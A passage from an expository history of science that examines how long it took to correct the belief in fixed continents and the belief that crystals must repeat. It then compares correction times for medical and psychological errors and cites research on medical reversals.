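Jeffreys also argued from earthquake waves that the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, was too stiff to let continents move. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, answered that rock can be rigid during an earthquake and still flow over millions of years. Scandinavia's slow rise since its ice sheet melted is evidence of this, because the rock underneath must flow for the land to rise. Holmes proposed in the late 1920s that heat from radioactive elements keeps the mantle circulating. Hot rock rises and spreads, carrying the continents along, then cools and sinks at the deep ocean trenches.

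In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes disputes the claim, made in many histories, that geologists rejected drift because it had no mechanism. In a shorter essay, *Continental Drift*, she notes that geologists read and cited Holmes widely, and that many thought he had found the cause, but American opposition continued. Later events support her. In the late 1960s, geologists accepted plate tectonics, the modern theory in which rigid plates carry the continents, as a description of motion, and they still debate what drives the plates. Jeffreys had refuted the forces Wegener proposed, but not drift itself.

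### What American geologists had in common

Oreskes attributes the American hostility to commitments that American geologists shared. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence instead of setting out to prove one, and Wegener seemed to them to have started with his conclusion. They also relied on uniformitarianism, the principle of explaining the past by the present. Drift threatened their routine practice of inferring ancient climates from fossils, because a continent in the tropics might not always have had tropical animals.

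The third commitment was to a particular model of isostasy. In the nineteenth century, George Airy had suggested that mountains float because they have deep roots of light rock, like icebergs. John Henry Pratt had suggested instead that the rock under mountains is less dense, down to a fixed depth. If h is the height of a mountain and D is Pratt's fixed depth, the two models give

Airy: depth of root = h × crust density / (mantle density − crust density)

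Pratt: density under the mountain = normal density × D / (D + h)

In Airy's model, a mountain 3 km high has a root about 17 km deep, if the crust and mantle have densities of 2.8 and 3.3 tonnes per cubic metre. In Pratt's model, the rock in and beneath the mountain is about 3% less dense than normal, if compensation is complete at a depth of 100 km. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie used Pratt's model to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. Colliding continents should crumple and thicken the crust, as in Airy's model, but American geologists kept Pratt's model and rejected drift.

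Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, note that this reasoning was flawed because the fit of Pratt's model to the American data did not show that Airy's model failed to fit them. More measurements would not have exposed this shared error, since each new survey that successfully used Pratt's assumption would have strengthened confidence in it.

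Oreskes's argument about method is less secure. Fano and Macchia cite the philosopher Ronald Giere on Rollin Chamberlin, whose father, also a geologist, named the method of multiple hypotheses. In 1926 Rollin listed 18 objections to drift, but he seemed more concerned to defend his father's theory of the Earth's origin than to weigh alternatives. The complaint about Wegener's method also came from Britain, where Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause", as quoted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*.

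Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, disputes the view, common among historians, that the 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists turned Americans against drift. Newman also denies that the papers given there justified rejecting every form of the theory.

In 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis gave opponents of drift another way to explain why separate continents had similar fossils. They proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between the continents and later subsided. Those fossils were the only evidence for the strips, but many geologists accepted the proposal. Willis called drift a "fairytale" in 1944.

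### Why the error varied by region

Opinion outside North America was more divided. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, spent part of 1923 in South America comparing its rocks with those he knew at home. Reginald Daly, a Harvard geologist and the leading American defender of drift, had persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington to pay for the trip. Du Toit found many more similarities, and in 1937 he assembled the evidence in *Our Wandering Continents*. The book had little effect in North America.

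Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory* says that the former connection between the southern continents was plain to geologists who worked there. Few North American geologists worked there, according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, and an ice age in the south was hard to reconcile with signs of a warm climate in the north. One supposed glacial deposit near Boston seemed to contradict Wegener because it lay close to the equator on his reconstructed map. Wegener doubted that it was correctly dated or glacial, and geologists later found that it was far older than first thought.

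Geologists had mapped sheets of rock in the Alps that had slid many kilometres over one another. In the 1920s the Swiss geologist Émile Argand attributed the mountains to Africa pushing into Europe, and his compatriot Léon Collet spread the idea in English. European émigrés also kept the question open in the United States. *Direct and Indirect Evidence*, a chapter of Oreskes's book, describes a student at the California Institute of Technology in the 1940s who learned about drift from the German seismologist Beno Gutenberg when most Americans considered the matter settled.

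Errors were more closely correlated among American geologists, who shared field areas, teachers and a model of isostasy, than between Americans and South Africans. Du Toit's opinion should therefore have counted for more than that of another geologist trained on the Appalachians. Still, the evidence for a regional pattern comes mostly from the writings of prominent people, since nobody polled geologists in the 1920s. Opposition to drift also extended beyond America, since Jeffreys was British and most European geologists were unconvinced. Switzerland lost its early lead in accepting drift. Helmut Weissert, a student in Zürich in the late 1960s, told the European Geosciences Union that the university in Bern did not teach plate tectonics, and that his own professor of Alpine geology found it interesting but said it did not work for the Alps.

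### Rocks that record their latitude

The debate reopened in the 1950s with evidence from physics. When lava cools, its iron minerals become magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field. That direction is horizontal at the magnetic equator and vertical at the poles, and if I is the angle below the horizontal and L is the latitude,

tan I = 2 × tan L

A lava with a magnetic angle of 49° formed at about 30° from the equator. If it now lies at 10°, either the continent has moved or the Earth's magnetic pole has.

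Patrick Blackett, a British physicist, had built an extremely sensitive magnetometer to test a theory about the origin of the Earth's magnetic field. The theory failed, but the instrument worked well on rocks, most of which are only very weakly magnetic. Blackett's group in London and Keith Runcorn's in Cambridge, later in Newcastle, used rocks of different ages to plot the apparent position of the magnetic pole over time.

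At first many geophysicists preferred to think that the pole had wandered. But if only the pole had moved, rocks from every continent should show the same polar path. The paths from Europe and North America differed consistently, and the difference disappeared if the Atlantic was closed up as Wegener had suggested. Runcorn, who had opposed drift, changed his mind. By the end of the decade, results from India and Australia also supported drift.

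Most geologists still waited to accept continental drift. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports two explanations from historians: geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to judge the results, and the specialists disagreed with one another. Waiting was reasonable for non-specialists, because rocks can lose or change their magnetism after they form.

### The magnetic stripes

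Meanwhile the US Office of Naval Research was paying for surveys of the sea floor, mainly for military reasons. Echo sounders showed that the Mid-Atlantic Ridge belongs to a chain of underwater mountains that runs through all the oceans. Ships also towed magnetometers, developed to find submarines, and recorded long stripes of slightly stronger and weaker magnetism on the ocean floor.

Harry Hess, a Princeton geologist, revived Holmes's idea in the early 1960s. He proposed that new sea floor forms at the ridges, moves outwards on both sides and sinks at the trenches. Robert Dietz named the process sea-floor spreading. It explained how continents could move without ploughing through the ocean floor, which Wegener's critics had thought they would have to do.

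Other researchers had found that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. In 1963 two British geophysicists, Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, combined this finding with the idea of seafloor spreading. If lava at a ridge records the direction of the field as it cools, and the floor then splits and moves apart, each reversal should leave a pair of magnetic stripes, one on each side of the ridge.

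Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had reached the same conclusion independently. *Nature* rejected his paper early in 1963, and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* rejected it later that year. One reviewer thought the idea was better suited to a cocktail party than to a serious journal. *Nature* published Vine and Matthews's paper that September. Morley had little new data, which partly excuses the reviewers, but Vine and Matthews also had little. The hypothesis was valuable because anyone with a ship could test it.

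The test was possible by 1966 because American researchers had dated the reversals on land by measuring the radioactive decay of potassium in lava flows. Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler, at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, then published magnetic profiles that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. The best profile was almost perfectly symmetrical about the ridge.

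The distances of the stripes from the ridge also matched the dates of the reversals. At a spreading rate of 4.5 cm a year on each side, the floor moves 45 km in a million years, so a reversal 0.7 million years ago should lie about 32 km from the ridge, and one 3.4 million years ago about 153 km. Researchers at Lamont also found the same sequence of reversals in cores of mud from the sea bed. The lava flows, the stripes and the mud had different sources of error, so a shared bias was unlikely to explain their agreement. Lamont also had no reason to favour drift, since several of its senior scientists opposed it.

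In 1967 and 1968, Jason Morgan at Princeton, and Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, worked out the geometry of rigid plates turning on a sphere. A worldwide network of seismographs, set up to detect nuclear tests, showed that earthquakes cluster along the edges of those plates.

### Who changed their minds, and when

In April 1967, geologists were still split between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who wanted more, according to Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*. Pellegrini's *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2019) summarises three studies of how opinion changed.

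A survey of American geologists by Nitecki and colleagues (1978) found that 22% had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% by 1977. Those who knew the new research well had mostly accepted the theory before 1970, while recent converts and firm opponents knew that research equally poorly. Messeri (1988) found that those who accepted drift in the late 1960s were mainly young scientists who had recently finished their degrees. Stewart (1986) found that geologists with more publications were less likely to accept the theory, and that only a couple of authors had visibly changed their minds from earlier papers to later ones.

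Pellegrini concludes that opponents did not convert but that supporters gained young followers as they took over university teaching. The survey figures make this unlikely to be the whole story. Suppose that careers last 40 years, so that 40% of those working in 1961 had left by 1977, and that every newcomer accepted drift but nobody else changed position. In a profession of constant size, acceptance would have risen from 22% to

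0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 100% = 53%

If the profession had doubled in size, the figure would be about 77%, still short of 87%, so many established geologists must have changed their minds. The 22% may also be too high, because it probably depends on what people remembered believing years earlier. Stewart's finding is weak evidence against conversion, since few scientists publish a paper to say they have changed their minds.

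Age probably mattered, but much less than it would if fields changed only when their leading scientists died. Hess was in his fifties when he proposed sea-floor spreading. According to *Tuzo Wilson and the acceptance of pre-Mesozoic continental drift* (Hoffman, 2014), Wilson, a Canadian geophysicist, spent the 1950s developing a theory of fixed continents and abandoned it in 1961, aged 52, in response to the rock magnetism results. Jeffreys, however, was still complaining of "biased propaganda" for drift in 1969, when he was 78.

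Pellegrini also argues that the new evidence cannot explain the change, because many converts had not read it. The philosophers Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja defended the role of evidence in 2020, and Pellegrini replied in 2022. Weber and Šešelja's position is more convincing. A geologist who studies fossils can reasonably accept the findings of specialists in magnetism without reading their papers, and those specialists did change their minds when the results came in. But geologists who deferred in this way could not have caught a mistake in the papers.

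### Was it reasonable to reject drift in the 1920s?

Fano and Macchia tried to answer this with Bayes' rule, using the evidence available around 1930. They gave drift a prior probability of 5% because it was speculative. They then estimated how likely each kind of evidence would be if drift were true and if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the factor by which that evidence multiplies the odds of drift.

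| Evidence | If drift is true | If drift is false | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coasts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct sign of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The factors multiply to 81, which turns prior odds of 5 to 95 into about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift was not rational, and say that small changes to the prior make little difference.

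A larger change, such as a prior of 1%, lowers the probability to 45%. The method also assumes that the types of evidence are independent, which may not be true. If the climate and fossil evidence are so closely related that they should count only once, the probability falls to 32%. A geologist who thought sunken land bridges explained the fossils fairly well would also have given the fossils a factor much smaller than 9. The calculation shows that drift deserved serious attention, but not that everyone should have believed it.

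Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, argues in *The Validation of Continental Drift* that the evidence from rocks on land was as good when geologists rejected drift as it was later. This supports Fano and Macchia, although the rocks alone had never persuaded most geologists. *Alfred Wegeners theorie van continentendrift en haar rivalen* (2021) treats the disagreement of 1915 to 1930 and the consensus of 1960 to 1975 as equally rational. That description fits geologists who doubted Wegener's theory better than those who called it unscientific. The existing theories had serious problems too. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes Daly's complaint in 1921 of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". It was therefore reasonable to withhold belief in drift, but not to stop investigating it.

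### The five dates

| Date | Fixed continents |
|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | Late nineteenth century in North America |
| Contrary evidence appears | 1912 (Wegener), mid-1950s (rock magnetism) |
| Decisive test | 1966 |
| Official guidance changes | Does not apply, though textbooks taught the new theory by about 1971 |
| Practice changes | 1967 to the early 1970s |

The correction took more than 55 years from Wegener's first paper and about 15 from the first strong magnetic evidence. With enough money, Du Toit and others could have extended the comparison of southern rocks at any time using existing technology. Nobody could have recorded the symmetrical magnetic stripes on the sea floor in the 1930s. The navy that later paid for the surveys wanted maps of the sea floor for reasons unrelated to Wegener's theory.

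## Quasicrystals, 1982 to 1992

Crystallographers had believed since the nineteenth century that the atoms in every crystal form a pattern that repeats exactly. In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist, found an alloy that was as orderly as a crystal but could not have a repeating pattern. Crystallographers gave up their belief within about ten years, whereas geologists took more than half a century to accept an equally basic idea, that continents move. The dates only partly support popular accounts of a lone discoverer whom other scientists rejected for years.

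### Why a repeating pattern cannot have five-fold symmetry

In 1784 the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy proposed that crystals get their shapes from identical blocks stacked in rows. The International Union of Crystallography later defined a crystal as a substance whose atoms form "a regularly ordered, repeating three-dimensional pattern", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011).

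A pattern has five-fold symmetry if it looks the same after a fifth of a full turn, or 72°. A repeating pattern can have only certain rotational symmetries, and we can work out which ones with a short argument.

1. Sliding a repeating pattern by certain distances in certain directions leaves it unchanged. Take the shortest such shift and call its length a.
2. Suppose that turning the pattern through an angle θ also leaves it unchanged. Then the shift turned by θ must leave the pattern unchanged too, and so must the shift turned by θ the other way.
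3. Make these two turned shifts one after the other. Their sideways parts cancel, so together they amount to a shift along the original direction, with length a × 2cos θ.
4. If 2cos θ is not a whole number, adding or subtracting the original shift enough times leaves a shift shorter than a. But a was the shortest, so 2cos θ must be a whole number.

| Symmetry | Angle θ | 2cos θ | Possible in a repeating pattern? |
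|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 180° | −2 | Yes |
| 3-fold | 120° | −1 | Yes |
| 4-fold | 90° | 0 | Yes |
| 5-fold | 72° | 0.618 | No |
| 6-fold | 60° | 1 | Yes |
| 8-fold | 45° | 1.414 | No |
| 10-fold | 36° | 1.618 | No |

The proof is correct. The mistake was to assume that every orderly solid repeats, and the evidence for that looked overwhelming. John Cahn, an American materials scientist who worked with Shechtman, points out that every crystal known in the nineteenth century had one of the 32 combinations of symmetries that repetition allows (Cahn (2001), in *Quasicrystals*). After 1912, crystallographers located atoms by passing X-rays through crystals. Their method assumed a repeating pattern, so each structure they solved seemed to confirm the assumption.

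### Sharp spots without repetition

A crystal scatters a beam of X-rays or electrons into sharp spots, because waves from its regular layers reinforce one another in a few directions and cancel in the others. Crystallographers knew that repeating patterns give sharp spots, and most also believed that only repeating patterns can. Gratias and Quiquandon (2019), in *Discovery of quasicrystals*, call this second belief a "widely accepted fallacy".

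Cahn's counterexample is the sum of two waves, one √2 times as long as the other. The sum never repeats, because √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers and so no distance holds a whole number of both waves. But it contains only two wavelengths. Diffraction separates an arrangement of atoms into its wavelengths, so atoms arranged this way would give sharp spots even though the arrangement never repeats. Such an arrangement is called quasiperiodic.

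Mathematicians had studied functions of this kind for decades. In 1974 the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose showed that two tile shapes, fitted together by certain rules, can cover a floor in a pattern that never repeats and is full of five-fold stars. The British crystallographer Alan Mackay put a dot at each corner of a Penrose tiling, shone light through the pattern and got sharp spots with ten-fold symmetry. In 1981 he warned that such a pattern "might go unrecognized if unexpected".

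According to *Fifty years of aperiodic crystals* (2012), quite a number of crystallographers knew by 1982 of real exceptions, crystals that do not repeat exactly. But these were ordinary crystals whose atoms were slightly displaced in a ripple that did not fit a whole number of times into the underlying pattern. Crystallographers could treat them as distorted versions of a repeating structure, and none had a forbidden symmetry, so the general belief survived.

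### Shechtman's alloy and the two years before publication

Shechtman was spending a sabbatical at the US National Bureau of Standards, studying aluminium alloys that had solidified very quickly. On 8 April 1982 he was looking at an alloy with 25% manganese by weight, too brittle for any practical use, when his electron microscope showed a ring of ten bright spots. He counted them in both directions and wrote "10 Fold ???" in his logbook. Tilting the sample revealed the full symmetry of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and six five-fold axes. (Diffraction doubles five-fold symmetry to ten-fold.)

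The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at fixed angles. In some metals the twins form wedges of 70.5°, so five of them fill a circle except for a gap of about 7° and can imitate five-fold symmetry. Shechtman tested this on the first day. If the sample was twinned, different spots should come from different wedges, but every spot came from the same grain. He narrowed the beam to 20 nanometres, too small an area to hold several twins, and still got the whole pattern, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011). Each twin would also have produced rows of evenly spaced spots, which the pattern lacked.

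Shechtman's colleagues were unimpressed. In *Transcript from an interview with Dan Shechtman* (2011), he says that his group leader put a textbook on X-ray diffraction on his desk, and later called him a disgrace and asked him to leave the group. Shechtman moved to another group but kept the same office and laboratory, and he says that it was "not traumatic". He remembers Cahn, his host, as encouraging, but *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery* (Hargittai, 2024) quotes Cahn as remembering that he said "Don't bother me, Danny, this is clearly twinning". Cahn had no reason to invent a story that embarrassed him, though the two men may be recalling different conversations.

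Shechtman wanted an explanation before he published, and he had none. Nobody in the metallurgy group knew of Mackay's experiment. He finished other work and went back to Israel in 1983. There was little further work on the finding until 1984, when Ilan Blech, one of his former professors, proposed a model made of icosahedra joined at their edges, all facing the same way but otherwise placed at random. The model was far less dense than a real metal, but the diffraction spots calculated from it fell in the right places.

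Shechtman and Blech sent a paper to the *Journal of Applied Physics* that summer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2011) says in its public account that it came back "seemingly by return of post". In a letter that Hargittai prints, the editor wrote that the journal was the wrong audience and that he was not judging the paper's technical quality. That may have been politeness, but Cahn also thought the paper was badly written. It was a long report on aluminium–manganese alloys with the new material "buried, in half a paragraph", and he suspected that they had hidden it there to get it past the referees.

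Cahn then saw the complete data for the first time and was convinced. He brought in Denis Gratias, a French crystallographer who already knew the mathematics of non-repeating patterns, and they wrote a much shorter paper with Shechtman that presented the experiment without a model. The bureau's internal review board feared "another polywater", a supposed new form of water that had embarrassed the bureau when it turned out to be contaminated water, and invited crystallographers to lecture on why five-fold symmetry was impossible. The board eventually approved the paper, which *Physical Review Letters* received on 9 October 1984 and published on 12 November.

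In Philadelphia, the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt had been working for about three years on a three-dimensional version of Penrose's tiling. Others had guessed that solids might have a similar structure, but Steinhardt (2012) says most had not made clear what this meant. Levine and Steinhardt had calculated the diffraction pattern such a solid would produce, and when Steinhardt saw a preprint of Shechtman's paper, he saw that its pattern was almost identical to theirs. They published on 24 December and named the material a quasicrystal.

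### Pauling's twinned crystals

In October 1985 Linus Pauling, who had won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, argued in *Nature* that the new materials were ordinary cubic crystals. He proposed that they had a very large unit cell (the block that repeats) with 1,168 atoms in roughly icosahedral clusters, and that several of these crystals had grown together as twins. According to Cahn, Pauling put the chance that this cell was wrong at 1 in 10,000. Pauling replaced it in *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal* (1987).

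Pauling had some grounds for doubt. Shechtman's grains were about two thousandths of a millimetre across, too small for X-ray measurements on a single grain, and rapid cooling had left defects that blurred the spots. Cahn's group had searched for a large unit cell, up to 2.5 nanometres wide, and found none, but the first cell Pauling proposed was 2.67 nanometres wide.

Pauling relied mainly on powder measurements, which use thousands of grains pointing in all directions and give only a list of spacings. A cubic crystal whose cell has width L can produce a spacing d only if (L/d)² is a whole number, and nearly every whole number is allowed. For the 820-atom cell, which is 2.34 nanometres wide, (L/d)² is near 137 when d = 0.2 nanometres, so neighbouring allowed spacings differ by only about 0.4%. *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (Pauling,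 1991) proposed a cell 5.62 nanometres wide, with about 12,100 atoms, for some other quasicrystals. For that cell, (L/d)² is near 790 at the same spacing, and the difference is about 0.06%. Almost any measured spacing will lie close to an allowed one, so a match in position is weak evidence for the proposed cell. Pauling also drew support from weak peaks that others usually took for noise, as he acknowledged in *Additional evidence from x-ray powder diffraction patterns* (Pauling, 1988).

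The quasicrystal theory has the same weakness, because it labels each spot with six whole numbers, which puts some allowed spot near any position. But it also predicts which spots will be strong, and Gratias and Quiquandon report that the measured intensities followed the prediction.

Researchers could also test Pauling's idea with a microscope, because a good enough one should show the boundaries between twinned crystals. Researchers in France took high-resolution images in January 1985, before Pauling's first letter, and found no twins. *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals*, a 2017 paper that revisits a form of twinning, acknowledges that nobody has detected twin boundaries in quasicrystals.

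Better samples provided the other test. In a quasicrystal, the distances between diffraction spots are related by the golden ratio, about 1.618, which is not a ratio of whole numbers. A repeating crystal can only approximate it, with ratios such as 8/5 = 1.6 or 13/8 = 1.625, so its spots are slightly displaced from those of a quasicrystal. Blurred spots can hide the difference, but if sharper spots still match the golden ratio, a repeating-crystal model needs a closer approximation. Each step to the next ratio multiplies the unit cell's volume by about 4.2, so four steps turn a cell of 1,000 atoms into one of more than 300,000.

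In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan made a stable quasicrystal of aluminium, copper and iron, which they could cool slowly to grow large, nearly perfect grains. Physics Today reports that X-ray measurements on such grains could match a repeating crystal only if each cell held hundreds of thousands of atoms. Cahn describes a later experiment that recorded about 1,200 spots from one grain, all of which fitted the quasicrystal theory with one adjustable length. Cahn knew of no report of anyone finding either of Pauling's first two structures. Pauling never conceded, and repeated his view to Hargittai in 1993, a year before he died.

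### How long the rejection lasted

Shechtman waited 31 months from his observation to its publication. The journal's rejection accounts for at most a few months of that, since he submitted nothing before the summer of 1984. Disbelief in his group probably discouraged him, but the lack of an explanation held him back at least as much. Mackay's first paper on the subject was already in print when Shechtman saw the ten spots, so a literature search might have given him the missing idea.

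After publication, laboratories in France reproduced the material by early 1985, and researchers around the world submitted about 300 papers on quasicrystals that year. Crystallographers could keep many of their methods, because an icosahedral quasicrystal can be described as a slice through a repeating pattern in six dimensions. André Katz illustrated the idea with graph paper at a seminar near Paris on 21 January 1985. He drew a line across the paper at an irrational slope and projected the centres of the squares it crossed onto another line. The projected points were separated by long and short gaps in an order that never repeats, although the grid itself does.

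Crystallographers were slower, and participants disagree about why. Gratias and Quiquandon say acceptance was easy everywhere except among some American crystallographers, whom they blame for the late change in the official definition of a crystal. Cahn also says Pauling's influence kept Americans out of the field. Physics Today says most crystallographers shared Pauling's suspicion. Shechtman says the international union would not accept evidence from electron microscopes, which are less precise than X-rays, and changed its position when he showed X-ray patterns from large grains at its 1987 meeting in Perth, Australia. His account fits the dates up to 1987 best and makes the crystallographers look cautious instead of stubborn. But electron microscopes were precise enough to show the symmetry, and X-rays could not have revealed it in the earlier, smaller grains.

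In 1992, eight years after the discovery was published, a committee of the union redefined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning one that gives sharp spots. Shechtman alone received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011, and the long gap before the prize may have made the resistance seem longer than it was.

### Did others see it first?

Mackay's warning suggests that earlier microscopists could have seen five-fold patterns and attributed them to twinned crystals. This is hard to check, because people rarely publish what they think is a flaw in a sample. Twinning was also often the right explanation, since five-fold twins are common in cubic metals.

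Some researchers came close to discovering quasicrystals. Pauling told Hargittai that he and his colleagues had described a magnesium–zinc–aluminium compound in 1952, and that others later found quasicrystals of it. In China, Ke Hsin Kuo's group saw apparent ten-fold symmetry in alloys full of tiny misaligned regions, and soon afterwards obtained five-fold patterns from a titanium alloy in work parallel to Shechtman's (*Ke Hsin Kuo*). Researchers at a French aluminium company found stable quasicrystals in commercial aluminium–copper–lithium alloys after 1984, so metallurgists had quite possibly handled quasicrystals without recognising them. None of this proves that anyone discarded a clear pattern before 1982.

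### The five dates

| Date | Crystals must repeat |
|---|---|
| Belief becomes standard | Nineteenth century |
| Contrary evidence appears | April 1982 (unpublished), November 1984 (published) |
| Decisive test | 1985 for most physicists, 1987 for most crystallographers |
| Official guidance changes | 1992 |
| Practice changes | From 1985 |

The correction took about five years, from Shechtman's first pattern to the X-ray evidence of 1987. For a little over half of that time, other laboratories could not read about the pattern.

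## How long correction took and what set the pace

Crystallographers accepted quasicrystals within a few years of the first paper, while psychologists took half a century to run a large test of their own small studies. Most of the other errors fell between these extremes.

### The dates side by side

The table gives a single year for most steps, even where the evidence supports only a range. The count of years runs from when researchers published good evidence against the belief to when practice changed, or to when official advice changed if nobody knows what happened to practice.

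| Belief | Standard by | Contrary evidence | Decisive test | Guidance changed | Practice changed | Years, evidence to test | Years, evidence to practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels at 299,776 km/s | 1941 | 1947 | 1950 | 1957 | 1953 | 3 | 6 |
| Rhythm drugs save lives | 1970s | 1983 | 1989 | 1989 | 1989 | 6 | 6 |
| Streptokinase is unproven | 1970s | 1977 | 1986 | 1987 | Late 1980s | 9 | About 10 |
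| Babies should sleep on their front | Mid-1950s | 1972 | 1988 | 1991 | 1989 | 16 | 17 |
| Acid and stress cause ulcers | 1940s | 1984 | 1990 | 1994 | About 1997 | 6 | About 13 |
| People should limit cholesterol in food | 1977 | 1965 | None | 2015 | Unclear | – | 38 |
| People should eat less fat of every kind | 1977 | 2000 | 2006 | 2005 | Unclear | 6 | 5 |
| Margarine is safer than butter | 1960s–70s | 1990 | 1990s | 2006 | 2006–2018 | Under 10 | 16–28 |
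| Babies at risk of allergy should avoid peanuts | 2000 | 2008 | 2015 | 2017 | 2017 | 7 | 9 |
| Willpower runs down markedly with use | Early 2000s | 2013 | 2016 | None issued | 2016, partly | 3 | 3 |
| Small studies are good enough | 1950s | 1962 | 2015 | Mid-2010s | Mid-2010s, partly | 53 | About 53 |
| A few known genes drive depression | 1990s | 2000 | 2019 | 2018 | 2010 | 19 | 10 |
| Continents do not move | Before 1900 | 1955 | 1966 | None issued | 1970 | 11 | 15 |
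| Crystals must repeat | Before 1900 | 1984 | 1987 | 1992 | 1985–1987 | 3 | 1–3 |

The median time from evidence to changed practice is about ten years. For the advice to limit cholesterol in food, the count starts in 1977 because the evidence against the advice was older than the advice itself.

Choosing the starting dates takes the most judgement. If the count began with Wegener's first paper, or with the stomach bacteria that Freedberg and Barron reported in 1940, correction would have taken more than 55 years for both continental drift and ulcers. The median would stay at ten years, because both cases were already in the slower half. Counting only published evidence also leaves out some delay before publication. Hampton's team recorded the nine deaths on lorcainide in 1980, and Shechtman saw the ten spots in 1982.

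The dates for practice are also uncertain, in this case because hardly anyone measured it. The 1997 date for ulcers is a guess at when most patients were getting antibiotics. The choice of decisive test can also be arbitrary. For front sleeping, it could be the studies of 1988 or the later fall in deaths in New Zealand. Official changes are the easiest to date, but they sometimes came years after specialists had accepted the correction, as with the speed of light and the definition of a crystal.

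In most rows, the wait for the decisive test took up at least half of the total time. Ulcers are an exception, and margarine probably is too. Practice often changed quickly after the test. This is partly true by definition, since a test counts as decisive only if most specialists changed their minds after it. But the tests themselves were often short. CAST, for example, took less than two years.

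### What held each error in place

Six of the errors lasted even though researchers already had the means to expose them. Cardiologists used extra heartbeats as a surrogate for deaths, though a trial that counted deaths needed only patients and money, not new technology. Much of the evidence on streptokinase and front sleeping was in separate papers that nobody had pooled. Paediatric bodies told parents to avoid peanuts without first testing that advice in a trial. Psychologists could have repeated their willpower experiments, or their small studies in general, at any time.

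Pooling the published studies would have helped correct the error about front sleeping, where each study was too small to be convincing, but it made the willpower error worse because the published studies on willpower had all been selected for positive results.

Other corrections had to wait for better tools or data. Geologists needed magnetic surveys of the sea floor, and psychiatric geneticists needed cheap genotyping and hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Nutrition researchers still have no feasible trial that would settle most of their questions, and the limit on dietary cholesterol ended after 38 years without such a trial. Shechtman already had the right instrument, but the accepted definition of a crystal made his result look like a flaw in the sample, which delayed him more than it delayed the field.

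Palmer's unsuccessful search for stomach bacteria probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. The acid theory seems to have lasted mainly because acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers.

### How often trials overturn established practice

People remember errors that lasted a long time or killed many patients, so these famous cases may not be typical. Studies of medical reversal avoid this problem by going through everything a journal published. A medical reversal occurs when a study finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or using an older treatment.

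*A decade of reversal* (2013) covers all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The results went against the practice in 146 (40%), supported it in 138 (38%) and were inconclusive in the other 79.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 3,017 randomised trials in JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. About 1,640 of them tested an established practice, and the review found 396 reversals, or 24%. It defined "established" broadly, to include any practice that a guideline recommended or that doctors used outside a trial. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found a lower rate in leading cancer journals, with 64 reversals among 495 randomised trials of established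 practices, or 13%.

None of these figures measures the share of medicine that is wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and journals may prefer results that upset accepted views. Failing to find a benefit is also weaker evidence against a practice than finding harm, especially in a small trial. When Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their 396 reversals against systematic reviews, the reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no systematic review.

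Guideline reversals seem less common. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* covers 129 guidelines from 1990 to 2019 that had at least two versions. Only ten contained a recommendation that a later version advised against without offering a replacement. This rate is hard to compare with the trial figures because one guideline can contain dozens of recommendations.

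Reversal studies count errors but do not measure how long they lasted. Herrera-Perez and colleagues say that doctors give up refuted practices slowly and with resistance, but their data do not test this. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn of "recalcitrant proponents of entrenched practices", which is plausible, but they do not measure it either. Some of the best figures on timing are still the sales of rhythm drugs after CAST, which show that doctors quickly dropped the drugs in the headlines but were slow to apply the lesson to similar ones.

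### Claims that outlive their refutation

Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, tracked citations of two observational studies from 1993 that linked vitamin E supplements to roughly 40% less heart disease. In January 2000 HOPE, a large randomised trial, found no benefit, and in 2004 a meta-analysis found that high doses slightly raised the risk of death.

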